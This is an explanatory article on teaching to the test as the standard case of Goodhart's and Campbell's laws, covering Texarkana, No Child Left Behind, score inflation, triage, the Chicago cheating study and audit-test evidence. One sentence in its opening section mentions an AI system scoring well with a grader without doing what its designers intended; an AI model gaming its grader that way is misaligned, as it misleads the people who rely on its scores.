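# Teaching to the test as the standard example of Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

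## What did Campbell and Goodhart say, and how did school tests become the standard example?

Teaching to the test means shaping lessons around the topics, question formats and sometimes the actual questions of a particular exam. It causes most concern with high-stakes tests, whose results bring rewards, penalties or strong pressure for pupils, teachers or schools. Critics argue that scores on such tests can rise faster than pupils learn.

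Campbell's law, named after the American social psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more corrupt the indicator becomes and the more it distorts the process it monitors. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Teaching to the test is a standard example of both laws, and writers on machine learning use it to explain why an AI system may score well with a grader without doing what its designers wanted.

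A school test covers a small sample of a domain, the whole body of knowledge and skill about which the score should support a conclusion. Nobody can test a fourteen-year-old on all of school mathematics, so the test's makers pick a few dozen questions and treat the answers as evidence about everything they left out. This inference works much like an opinion poll, and it holds only while performance on the sample reflects performance on the rest of the domain.

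Suppose the domain is a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the test consists of 40 of them, drawn at random. A pupil who knows 60 per cent of the domain will get about 24 right, give or take three. Suppose the teacher has seen the list and drills the class on it. The pupil learns the missing 16 words and scores 40, but now knows 6,016 words instead of 6,000. The score has gone up by 40 percentage points and mastery of the domain by 0.16 of a point. Nearly all of the gain is score inflation, the part of a rise in test scores that does not reflect greater mastery of the domain. The 16 words are still real learning, and in less extreme cases the real part may be much larger, so one has to ask how much of any actual rise in scores is inflation.

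### Campbell's two laws

Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, was writing about evaluation research, a new speciality that tried to find out whether social programmes had worked. He also discussed what happens to statistics once governments act on them, offering some "pessimistic laws" that he applied to "at least" the American scene. He wrote that the more people use a numerical indicator to make social decisions, the more it will come under "corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt" the very processes it was meant to track. Later writers usually combine these two claims, one about the indicator and one about the process it measures, into a single law.

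Campbell drew on a series of cases and described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal". He began with Chicago, where officials used elaborate safeguards against fraud in voting but very few in the census. People still distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, so some people always had a reason to tamper with them, whereas hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

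Campbell's next example was police departments under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. He drew on the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who found officers failing to record complaints, or recording them only once they had solved the crime. Worse, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, because each confession improved the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. In a government employment office, when managers counted the cases each staff member handled, staff conducted hurried, useless interviews. When managers counted job placements, staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

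Campbell's next case is school tests, followed by two others. A Soviet nail factory made the largest nails when planners set its target by weight and the smallest when they set it by number. In Vietnam, the American military began counting enemy bodies left on the battlefield because earlier casualty estimates were unbelievable. It then judged units by the count, and having bodies to count became a goal in itself. Campbell attributed the My Lai massacre to this pressure, a claim much stronger than the evidence he gave could support.

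These are all cases in which an indicator failed, and Campbell did not count the ones that held up. He came closest to testing his claim with the Chicago comparison, which sets a heavily used number beside a little-used one from the same city. His paper also includes a possible counterexample, the cost-of-living index. He listed it among the statistics already recognised as tools of decision-making, but a few pages later he said it seemed "relatively immune to distortion". If so, heavy use does not always ruin an indicator, and something about how officials produce that index must protect it.

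### Texarkana

For education, Campbell relied on a 1971 article by the evaluation researcher Robert Stake about a "performance contracting" experiment in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas. Private contractors used teaching machines and individualised lessons to give extra instruction in the schools to children who had fallen behind. Their pay depended on how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to specific questions on the final test.

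The contractors argued in their defence that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, and that they had produced higher scores. Campbell called this a "logical-positivist" argument, after the philosophical school that tied the meaning of a concept to the procedure for measuring it. He reported that most people thought the affair scandalous. The defence is not obviously wrong as a reading of the contract. It fails only because the schools wanted the score as evidence of something else, which nobody had written into the contract.

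Texarkana is an extreme case, however. The contractors were outside firms, paid per pupil, and they had obtained the questions, so their conduct was closer to cheating than to an ordinary teacher's exam preparation. Campbell saw that the milder cases were the difficult ones. He noted that people were still debating whether it was acceptable to tutor pupils on similar questions from other tests. He also passed on rumours from compensatory education, the programmes for disadvantaged children, that some staff ran the opening test in a way that kept scores low, so that the later gain would look bigger, and that others took in only the lowest scorers. Part of a very low score is usually bad luck, so such pupils tend to do better on a second test whatever they are taught.

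Campbell thought achievement tests "may well be valuable indicators of general school achievement" when teachers teach normally and aim for general competence. Once teachers work for the scores themselves, he argued, the tests lose that value and also distort education in undesirable ways. He thought that similar biases affected tests in ordinary courses and entrance examinations. Under his general law, corruption increases the more an indicator is used, but his remarks on tests seem to allow only two cases, normal teaching and teaching for the scores. Most schools fall somewhere in between, because their teachers want good scores and also want their pupils to learn. Campbell gave no way to predict how much distortion a given amount of pressure would cause.

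Campbell also proposed remedies. An outside evaluator had exposed the Texarkana contractors, and in a later contracting study the Seattle teachers' union acted as the watchdog. Campbell wanted researchers to study how such exposures come about, and which indicators seemed immune to corruption, and to build the same checks into permanent institutions. He and many other commentators assumed that using several imperfect indicators at once would ease the problem, but he noted that V. F. Ridgeway, who had written about performance measures in 1956, doubted it.

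Earlier in the paper, Campbell made another recommendation that applies to schools. He said evaluators should use their methods to judge only policies, and should refuse to judge individual people, whether administrators, pupils or welfare recipients. He gave a moral reason and a cowardly one. The cowardly reason was that people whose careers are at stake have the power to sabotage the evaluation, and they will try.

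### Goodhart's footnote

Goodhart's law came out of British monetary policy, and Goodhart (1997) described its origins in *Whither Now?*, in an account partly critical of himself. After he joined the Bank of England in 1968, the Bank asked him to find out whether national income and interest rates could be used to predict the demand for money, or how much money people would hold. The estimates, published in 1970, suggested that they could. The relationship looked stable both for M1, a narrow measure of money, and for £M3, a broad measure that included interest-bearing deposits.

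The Bank wanted to abolish its direct limits on bank lending and used this result as one of its arguments. If the relationship was stable, the Bank could control the quantity of money through interest rates alone. It removed the limits in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money grew far faster than the equation predicted, although interest rates had reached 13 per cent by the autumn of 1973. The equation had broken down within a couple of years of being estimated, though M1 continued to behave as predicted. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern abroad. These equations did badly in most developed countries, but the one that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

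He used that observation at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference and published the papers the following year, identifies his *Problems of Monetary Management* as the law's first appearance. In the usual quotation, any regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In his memoir, Goodhart remembered the wording as "will collapse" and called the law "a jocular footnote". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account posted on a central-banking blog, he describes it as a throwaway line based on "some limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis.

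In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, the economist Steele (1999) explained the logic with wedding rings. Ring sales in April may predict weddings in June and births a year or so later. The correlation is real, but a government could not slow population growth by restricting ring sales, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation depended on people's habits under the old rules, and the new rule gives them a reason to change those habits.

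Goodhart's own explanation of the British episode differs slightly from what most people now take his law to mean. He attributed much of the breakdown to deregulation. Banks that were newly free to compete offered much better interest rates on deposits, which attracted a lot of money. Nobody was trying to make £M3 look good, whereas teachers in a school know what the target is and have a motive to hit it. The blog account covers that sort of response too. It adds that authorities want to show success against the targets they set, so they may change their own behaviour, or ignore it when they suspect that those they regulate are manipulating the result.

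### The popular wording

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the best-known version of the law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her article on the spread of auditing in British universities. Strathern was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had published a chapter on the history of accountability the year before. Hoskin gave the idea its general form, "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and attached Goodhart's name to it.

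Strathern's passage does concern examinations. In her next sentence, she wrote that the more people come to expect a 2.1, the upper second-class degree that many British students hope for, the poorer it becomes "as a discriminator of individual performances". Following Hoskin, she then traced the modern idea of accountability to Britain around 1800 and linked it with written examinations that could be marked in numbers. The law was therefore already attached to education when it took its popular form.

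But her point was about the loss of a ranking, which is not quite the same as score inflation. A grade that nearly everybody reaches cannot be used to tell students apart, even if every student has fully earned it. The usual complaint against teaching to the test is that scores overstate what students know, which would be a problem even if the scores still ranked every student correctly.

In everyday use, people drop the distinction. *Big data*, a post by the British think tank Radix UK, explains Goodhart's law by saying that exam results improve over time because teachers teach to the test, as though this accounted for the whole improvement. Whether it does is an empirical question that the law cannot settle.

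### Priority, and how the laws differ

Jeff Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell should have the credit, because versions of his law go back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, allow that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence". Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, puts Campbell first and Goodhart second, each working independently, but he cites Rodamar, so his account is not separate evidence. The dates are consistent with this order. Campbell gave a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference, and his 1976 text cites his own work from 1971 for its comparison of social indicators with votes. But neither man was the first to notice the problem. Ridgeway's essay dates from 1956, and Campbell cited studies of Soviet factories published in 1954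 and 1957.

The difference in content matters more for schools. Goodhart's law implies that the relationship between test scores and pupils' knowledge will break down, but it implies nothing about whether pupils are worse off. Campbell's law adds that the teaching itself suffers.

Test scores can become misleading without education getting worse, and the reverse can also happen. If staff depress the scores on an opening test, they spoil the measurement of progress, but the lessons may be as good as ever. If a school drops music to make room for mathematics, its mathematics scores may remain accurate while its pupils' education gets narrower. Evidence of inflated scores therefore doesn't show that teaching has got worse, and a critic who invokes Campbell's law in full has to show both.

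### No Child Left Behind

A federal law later put the kind of pressure Campbell had worried about on almost every American public school. The No Child Left Behind Act (NCLB), which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8 (roughly ages eight to fourteen) and once in high school. Less frequent science tests followed. Each state chose its own tests and the score that counted as "proficient", but it had to set yearly targets that rose to 100% proficiency in 2014. The targets applied separately to groups within a school, such as poor pupils, ethnic minorities, pupils with disabilities and those still learning English, so one group's results could make the whole school fail.

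The penalties fell on schools that received Title I money, the federal aid for schools with many poor pupils, and they grew with each year of failure:

- After two years of missed targets, pupils could transfer to another public school in the district.
- After three, the district had to pay for outside tutoring.
- After four, it had to take corrective action, such as replacing staff or bringing in a new curriculum.
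- After five, it had to plan a restructuring, which could mean a state takeover or conversion to a charter school.

States that took the money also had to take part every two years in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils, with no consequences for them or their schools. The Act thus paired a high-stakes measure with a low-stakes one, rather like Campbell's example of votes and the census. It also let the states define their own success, a situation in which Goodhart expected authorities to be tempted.

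Universal proficiency was never achievable, and from 2012 the federal Department of Education excused most states from the deadline. In December 2015 Congress replaced NCLB with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which kept the annual tests in the same grades but dropped the 100 per cent goal and the escalating federal penalties. States now set their own goals and choose their own remedies, though they must still intervene in the lowest-performing 5 per cent of Title I schools. They must also judge schools on at least one further measure of quality, and many chose chronic absence. This is closer to the multiple indicators Campbell favoured, but the law requires the academic measures together to count for much more than the additional ones.

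## How can teaching to a test raise scores more than learning?

NCLB required schools to raise their scores and let them decide how. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classifies the ways teachers prepare pupils for a high-stakes test. Teachers can spend more time teaching, work harder, teach more effectively, reallocate time from untested to tested material, align their lessons with the test, coach pupils in its incidental features, or cheat.

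Supporters of high-stakes testing hope it will lead to more teaching time, harder work and better teaching. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, thinks all three are likely to produce real gains, at least up to a point. Cheating raises scores but teaches pupils almost nothing. Coaching usually inflates scores or wastes time. For example, one preparation book for the Massachusetts tests advised pupils to memorise the most common Pythagorean triples, such as 3:4:5. A pupil who does so can find the missing side of many test triangles without understanding the theorem. Coaching is useful in the rare case where a question format is so strange that it would stop pupils from showing what they know.

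Reallocation and alignment can improve learning or inflate scores. Koretz's 2015 list treats alignment as part of reallocation, which makes sense because time spent matching lessons to a test is taken from other material. Pupils gain if a teacher drops something trivial to make room for something important, but if the dropped material matters just as much and never appears on the test, their scores rise more than their knowledge does.

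### A worked example

Suppose a domain has ten equally important topics and the test always covers the same four. Pupils start with 50 per cent mastery of every topic. Over the next year their teachers shift teaching time to the four tested topics, where mastery rises to 70 per cent. The change in pupils' average mastery of the whole domain depends on what happens to the other six.

| Untested topics | Change in test score | Change in mastery of the domain | Inflation |
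|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 50% | +20 | +8 | 12 |
| Fall to 40% | +20 | +2 | 18 |
| Fall to 30% | +20 | −4 | 24 |

The test score rises by 20 points in all three cases, so it doesn't show that the pupils in the last case know less than they did a year earlier. The score is inflated even in the first case, where nobody has lost any knowledge, because it implies a 20-point gain across the whole domain and the real gain is 8.

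Each topic has a weight on the test and a weight in the domain, and both sets of weights add up to 1. In the example, a tested topic has a test weight of 0.25, an untested topic has a test weight of 0, and every topic has a domain weight of 0.1. The general formula is:

inflation = Σ (test weight − domain weight) × change in mastery

The sum runs over all the topics. When mastery of the untested topics falls to 40 per cent, each tested topic contributes 0.15 × 20 = 3 points and each untested one contributes −0.1 × −10 = 1 point, for a total of 12 + 6 = 18. If mastery rises equally on every topic, the terms cancel and there is no inflation, however unrepresentative the test is. Reallocation therefore inflates scores only when the test's weights differ from the domain's and teaching follows the test's weights.

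The formula works only if pupils' scores on a topic match their mastery of it, and coaching breaks that match. If tricks add another 5 points on each tested topic without improving understanding, the test score rises by 25 points instead of 20, and the extra 5 are all inflation. Koretz likewise distinguishes coaching, which distorts the results for individual topics, from reallocation, which can leave every topic's result accurate and still make the total misleading.

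### Predictable tests

Teachers can favour the tested topics only if they know in advance which ones they are. The test's makers could draw four of the ten topics at random each year, after the teaching was over. A class with 70 per cent mastery of four topics and 40 per cent mastery of the other six would then score 52 per cent on average, which equals its mastery of the domain. Its teachers would also have had no reason to neglect those six topics.

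Real tests are much easier to predict. Koretz and two colleagues, Holcombe and Jennings, compared the mathematics tests that New York and Massachusetts gave from 2006 to 2008 with each state's standards, its official list of what pupils should learn. Over the three years, the Massachusetts eighth-grade test included questions on 90 per cent of the standards, and New York's on only 58 per cent. One New York algebra standard, on the angles formed when a line crosses parallel lines, came up six times in the programme's first four years. Another, on understanding that the same numerical information can be shown in arithmetic, algebra or a graph, never came up.

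The questions also followed patterns. Of the 12 questions on applying percentages that New York set over five years, 11 gave a starting amount and a percentage and asked for either their product or the total after adding or subtracting it. Four of the five questions on comparing numbers in scientific notation asked which of four powers-of-ten expressions was largest. A teacher could coach pupils who don't know what an exponent is to pick the expression with the biggest exponent and, in a tie, the one with the biggest number in front.

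Koretz gives several reasons why tests use similar questions from year to year. Adapting an old question costs less than inventing a new one, and parents and teachers protest when a high-stakes test surprises them. Test makers also want this year's scores to be comparable with last year's, and similar questions reduce random error in the comparison. He argues that when the stakes are high, the resulting estimate is more precise but often badly misleading.

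Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, looked for signs that schools were using this predictability. They analysed question-by-question results from three states' mathematics and reading tests. A small number of standards typically accounted for a large share of the points, and the tests consistently left others out. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more weight in earlier years. Reallocation and coaching would both produce this pattern, but it might also arise if test makers favour the standards that everyone considers central, since teachers would probably have spent more time on those anyway.

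### Is a good test worth teaching to?

A common reply is that schools need better tests, because teaching to a demanding test that matches the curriculum is simply teaching the curriculum. Brookings' *Teaching to the test* takes this view, arguing that good tests are the ones that should influence teachers, so the better the test, the less there is to worry about. Blazar and Pollard (2017), in *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction*, note the same possibility for tests built around realistic tasks. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* gives some indirect support. It reports that teachers whose pupils faced only tests of simple skills did not spend time on higher-order thinking, which suggests that a richer test may broaden teaching.

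Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, agreed that there are many reasons to align tests with the curriculum, but argued that alignment is not enough to prevent inflation. In the worked example, all four tested topics belong to the domain, but the score is still inflated by 18 points because the test leaves out the other six. A short test always has to leave out most of the domain.

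In an interview with Eduwonkette (2008), *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, Koretz added that too much alignment can make score inflation worse, because it focuses attention on the particular way one state's standards present a skill and so makes the test more predictable. He pointed out that some of the most serious inflation on record came from Kentucky, whose tests were based on standards.

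Richard Phelps, a defender of standardised testing, asked in the Nonpartisan Education Review's *Teaching to the test* how a responsible teacher can avoid teaching to a test that thoroughly covers the standards. This is a fair objection, because a teacher can't avoid it in that case and shouldn't try. But the objection doesn't apply to a test that includes questions on only 58 per cent of the standards over three years.

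Another objection is that pupils may do well on a state test and badly on a national one because the two tests follow different standards. Education Week (2008) reported this argument from a critic named Carey. On this view, a state's schools are responsible only for what the state asked them to teach. Koretz replies with a hypothetical employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington who hires school leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. The three places had different standards, but the employer expects the same mathematics from everyone. Koretz's point is that most people who rely on a score want to know how well pupils have learned the subject, which the standards only approximate.

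Carey's point still has some force when the aim is to judge teachers, who may have had no say in the standards, but less when it is to work out from the score what pupils know.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because under the formula reallocation doesn't inflate scores if the test's weights match those of the domain. The economist Eric Hanushek proposed something like this in 2009. States would build a large bank of questions covering all the relevant material and give each pupil a random selection. They could publish the bank in advance, since the only way to prepare would be to learn the subject. Koretz supports varying the questions, but says testing specialists have hardly studied how much variation is needed, or how to keep scores comparable when the questions vary. In 2005 he also recommended attainable targets, several measures instead of one, and a larger role for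 professional judgement.

### When only part of the job counts

Even a perfect mathematics test does not measure what students learn in history. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in 1991, in a model of a worker who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. If the employer pays a bonus for the measurable tasks, the worker spends more time on them and less on the rest. A stronger bonus causes a bigger shift. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer does better with a weak bonus or a fixed salary alone. This can be true even when the employer measures the rewarded tasks perfectly.

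The argument holds only if the tasks compete for the worker's effort and the worker will do a reasonable job on salary alone. School subjects compete for limited hours, but they also help one another, since a child who reads better can learn more history. People who believe that teachers without incentives do too little of everything may consider incentives worthwhile despite some distortion.

Under NCLB, schools moved time between subjects. The main evidence is the Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008), which analyses a nationally representative survey of 349 school districts from November 2006 to February 2007. Since 2001–02, 62 per cent of districts had increased elementary school time for English, mathematics or both, and 44 per cent had done so while cutting time for something else. The average increase was 141 minutes a week in districts that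 added English time and 89 in those that added mathematics time. Cuts in social studies averaged 76 minutes a week, from 239 to 164, and cuts in science were almost as large.

Those averages cover only the districts that made a change. About 36 per cent of all districts cut social studies, so if the others kept the same hours, the average loss across the country was about 27 minutes a week. District officials gave these numbers by comparing the present with five years earlier, without anyone timing lessons.

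The federal Department of Education thought critics were exaggerating. Its press secretary told Education Week (2007) that total teaching time in grades 1 to 4 had grown by two hours a week over 15 years, and that at most 2 per cent of elementary schools had cut art, music or physical education by half an hour or more a week. The second figure seems to cover a single year, 2003–04 to 2004–05. If 2 per cent of schools made such cuts each year, about 10 per cent would have done so after five years. That is not far from the survey's figures of 16 per cent of districts for art and music and 9 per cent for physical education, so the two sources may conflict less than they seem to. The survey also found that more districts had cut social studies and science than had cut art, music or physical education.

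Moving time from science to mathematics narrows pupils' education, as dropping music for mathematics does, but it does not in itself inflate their mathematics scores. The loss in science may not show up in any score.

### Pupils near the pass mark

NCLB judged schools mainly by the percentage of pupils who reached "proficient", which gave schools a reason to focus on pupils just below the pass mark. If the pass mark is 60, raising one pupil's score from 58 to 61 gains the school a pass, while raising another's from 20 to 45 gains it nothing. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) lists this focus among the side effects of such systems and calls it "triage", after the sorting of casualties by how much treatment can help them.

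In *Left Behind By Design* (working paper 2007, journal article 2010), Neal and Schanzenbach tested for triage in Chicago. They compared fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002, after NCLB attached stakes to it, with similar pupils who took it a year earlier. They also compared sixth-graders before and after the city introduced its own stakes in 1996. Scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range. The lowest achievers did no better in mathematics or reading, and the evidence of gains among the highest achievers was mixed.

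They inferred that the level of the pass mark determines how teachers divide their time among pupils. This is an interpretation of the scores, since they did not observe the lessons, but it is hard to see why a general improvement in teaching would have missed the weakest pupils. The gains among pupils in the middle may also have been real. If so, each pupil's score would be accurate, but the rise in the pass rate would still misrepresent how the school's pupils as a whole were doing.

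### Cheating

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. They used pupils' answers to every question on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test, for grades 3 to 7 from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 40,000 classroom-years.

They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and were poor the next, because gains from altered answers don't carry over the way learning tends to. They ranked each class's gain from 0 to 1 against other classes in the same subject, grade and year, then added the square of this year's rank to the square of one minus next year's rank. A class that ranked 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next gets 1.71 out of a possible 2, while a class in the middle both years gets 0.5. They also looked for suspicious patterns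 of answers, such as a block of identical answers from many pupils, or a class that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Either sign can occur by chance. In most classrooms the two were only weakly related, but among those with the most suspicious answers, the proportion with a jump and a fall in scores was much higher. Jacob and Levitt took the excess over what the weak relationship would predict as their estimate of cheating, which ranged from 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classrooms, depending on where they set the cut-offs.

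Several checks support the estimate. The method found no cheating in imaginary classes made by shuffling pupils. When the school system retested some classes under supervision, scores fell sharply in those the method had flagged, while classes it had not flagged kept their gains. The method also misses a lot of cheating, catching only 4 per cent of cases in a simulation that changed three answers for a quarter of a class. And the estimate leaves out teachers filling in questions that pupils had left blank at the end, which seemed to be quite common. The test had no penalty for guessing, so this could only raise scores.

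Cheating also increased under pressure. After Chicago raised the stakes in 1996, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in others. The stakes for pupils may matter as well as those for schools. Andrews (2016) reported in *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* that graders had raised the scores of 40 per cent of the pupils who fell just short of passing New York's high school exit exams.

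The Chicago pattern fits a suspicion Koretz shared with Eduwonkette that every kind of score inflation is worst in low-achieving schools. Those schools have to make the fastest gains, sometimes faster than anyone knows how to produce by honest teaching. Koretz said in 2008 that very few serious studies had examined the question.

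## How much of the rise in high-stakes scores is real?

Researchers usually measure score inflation with an audit test, a second test of the same domain that pupils have not specifically prepared for. If pupils have learned more mathematics, their scores should rise on both tests. If they gain 20 points on the high-stakes test and 2 on the audit test, the estimated inflation is 18 points.

In the earlier example, mastery rose by 20 points on the four tested topics and fell by 10 on the other six. An audit test covering all ten topics would show an average gain of 2 points, which means that 18 of the 20 points gained on the high-stakes test were inflation. An audit covering two of the tested topics and two of the neglected ones would show a gain of 5 points and put inflation at 15. An audit test that is too similar to the high-stakes test therefore understates inflation, while one that is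 too different may cover material the school never set out to teach.

Ho and Polikoff list other reasons why two tests may show different gains. Weak pupils may stop taking the high-stakes test but still take the audit test, or pupils may start trying harder on the high-stakes test. If pupils try equally less on the audit test each year, the gains can still be compared, because the earlier and later audit scores are lowered by the same amount. A growing difference in effort would look like score inflation.

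### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor, urban school district, which they kept anonymous. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test (Test C) until the spring of 1986, then switched to a similar one (Test B). In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. Teachers there had had no reason to prepare pupils for that test for four years.

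The district reported scores as grade equivalents, which give the school year and month in which an average pupil would reach that score. An average third-grader tested in spring scores about 3.7, meaning the seventh month of grade 3. The median school's mathematics scores were:

| Year | Test | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, as the district's own test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
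| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

By the district's own figures, its schools' scores fell when the new test was introduced and then returned to their earlier level. On Test C, however, the schools scored four months lower in 1990 than in 1986. The 1990 gap between the two tests was larger than it looks, because Test C compared pupils with a group tested seven years earlier than the group used for Test B. With newer figures from Test C's publisher, the median school's score dropped to 3.7, six months below its score on Test B.

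The schools scored 3.7 both on Test B when it was new to them and on Test C after they had stopped preparing for it. The tests are not identical, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that most of the rise on Test B was inflation. Preparation had probably inflated the 1986 score on Test C too, so the later fall does not mean that pupils knew less mathematics than before.

About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, which allowed a more direct comparison. In mathematics, the median pupil scored at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B but 16 percentile points and seven months lower on Test C.

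The gap varied a lot between schools. One school scored three years and three months lower on Test C than on Test B, and five scored at least a year lower. Only five did better on Test C, by about three months at most. The change in a school's Test C score was almost unrelated to its ethnic make-up or poverty, although the researchers had expected more inflation where there were more minority pupils. This is only weak evidence against Koretz's later suspicion about low-achieving schools, because most schools in the district were poor.

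The reading results were less consistent. Scores on Test C had fallen by about four months since 1986, as in mathematics, but in 1990 the median pupil had the same grade equivalent on Test B and Test C. This may be because there was hardly any gain on Test B to inflate. Reading scores on that test dropped by eight months when the district changed tests and rose by only one month over the next three years.

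### Phelps's objections

Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, objects that this influential study never got beyond a conference paper with preliminary results. Nobody can repeat it, because the researchers named neither the district nor the tests. They were protecting the district because another one had pulled out weeks before testing, citing the political risk. Phelps replies that naming the tests would not threaten anyone's privacy, although it might have helped people work out which district it was.

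Phelps also doubts that the stakes were high. The paper describes the testing programme only as one "which is perceived as high-stakes", without specifying rewards or penalties. The dispute is partly about definitions. Some of the researchers counted a test as high-stakes if newspapers used it to rank schools, whereas Phelps requires direct consequences, such as a pupil being refused a diploma or a teacher losing a job. The choice of definition affects what one can blame for the inflation, but not whether the scores were inflated.

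Phelps also objects that tests by different publishers cover different material, and that the curriculum may have changed in four years. The study's best evidence against this is a third test, which the researchers wrote to match the content of Test B and the district's curriculum, but with different kinds of question, some open-ended. Such questions are harder, so the researchers used the scores of pupils in two other districts to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. The district's pupils still scored 15 percentile points and seven months lower than on Test B in mathematics, and 7 points and three months lower in reading. A change of curriculum cannot easily explain these gaps.

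Phelps (2017), in *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, argues that lax security is both necessary and sufficient for score inflation. He says that college entrance and professional licensing exams, which have high stakes and tight security, show no inflation. In the 1980s a West Virginia doctor, John Cannell, found that every state using nationally standardised commercial tests reported above-average results. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Schools often gave these tests themselves and reused the same questions for years, and Cannell mainly blamed cheating.

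Phelps's own analysis of Cannell's data gives this theory little support. For 20 states, he estimated how inflation on the commercial tests varied with security, the reuse of questions, general achievement and whether the state had a high-stakes test. States with a high-stakes test had somewhat less inflation, though the result was not statistically significant at the usual level. Security made no detectable difference, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction from what his theory predicts. Phelps concedes that this was a poor test of the theory, because some states may have described the security of a different exam. Even tight security can't stop teachers from preparing pupils for the topics and formats of earlier years' tests.

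Phelps's most important objection is that pupils had no reason to try hard on a test that researchers brought in, so their scores on Test C may have understated what they knew. The researchers had worried about this too, so a few weeks after the district's own testing they gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions but the same content and format. If pupils were not trying on the researchers' tests, they should have scored lower on this one than on the district's. Their scores in reading, mathematics and vocabulary differed from their district results by no more than one month.

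This is also evidence against leaked questions as the main cause, because a pupil who had memorised the answers to the district's form would have done worse on the parallel one. Something that all forms of Test B shared seems to have helped pupils, as one would expect from reallocation or coaching.

The check is not conclusive. The researchers acknowledged that practice on the first form might have raised scores on the second and hidden a loss of effort. But practice would have had to offset that loss almost exactly in all three subjects, and lost effort would have had to lower mathematics scores by six or seven months to explain the gap in that subject. Phelps replies that if the stakes made no difference to effort, perhaps there were no stakes. That follows only if the stakes applied to the pupils. Eight-year-olds may try equally hard on any test their teacher gives them, while the teacher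 worries about the school's published score.

### State tests and NAEP

Results from one unnamed district can't show how common score inflation is, so researchers have mostly compared gains on state tests with gains on NAEP. They measure both in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

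In *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, a 1998 study for the American research organisation RAND, Koretz and Barron examined whether large gains on Kentucky's test reflected real learning. Fourth-grade reading scores had risen sharply on that test between 1992 and 1994 but fallen slightly on NAEP, although the state had designed its test to measure similar skills. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found that Kentucky educators attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

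Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reported that Kentucky's fourth-graders read better in 1998 than in 1994, and that a researcher had ruled out the exclusion of pupils with disabilities as the explanation. This does not make the earlier jump real, but it suggests that a state can make real progress soon after a period of inflated scores.

Texas mattered more politically, because its system was the main model for NCLB. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) found that fourth-graders' reading gains were several times larger on the state test than on NAEP. The state test also showed black and Hispanic pupils catching up with white pupils, but NAEP did not. In fourth-grade mathematics, however, Texas's NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, much more than in the country as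 a whole. The state test showed even larger gains over a slightly later period.

Another RAND team had praised Texas's NAEP results a few months earlier, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasted the two reports. They conflict less than they appear to, because Texas could have made real progress in mathematics while gains on its own test overstated that progress.

The table shows the Texas reading results from Klein and colleagues, along with three comparisons that Ho and Polikoff report. All gains are in standard deviations.

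| Where and when | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, grade 4 reading, 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| New York, grade 8 mathematics, 2005–09 | more than 0.5 | less than 0.1 |
| 26 states, average, 2003–05 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
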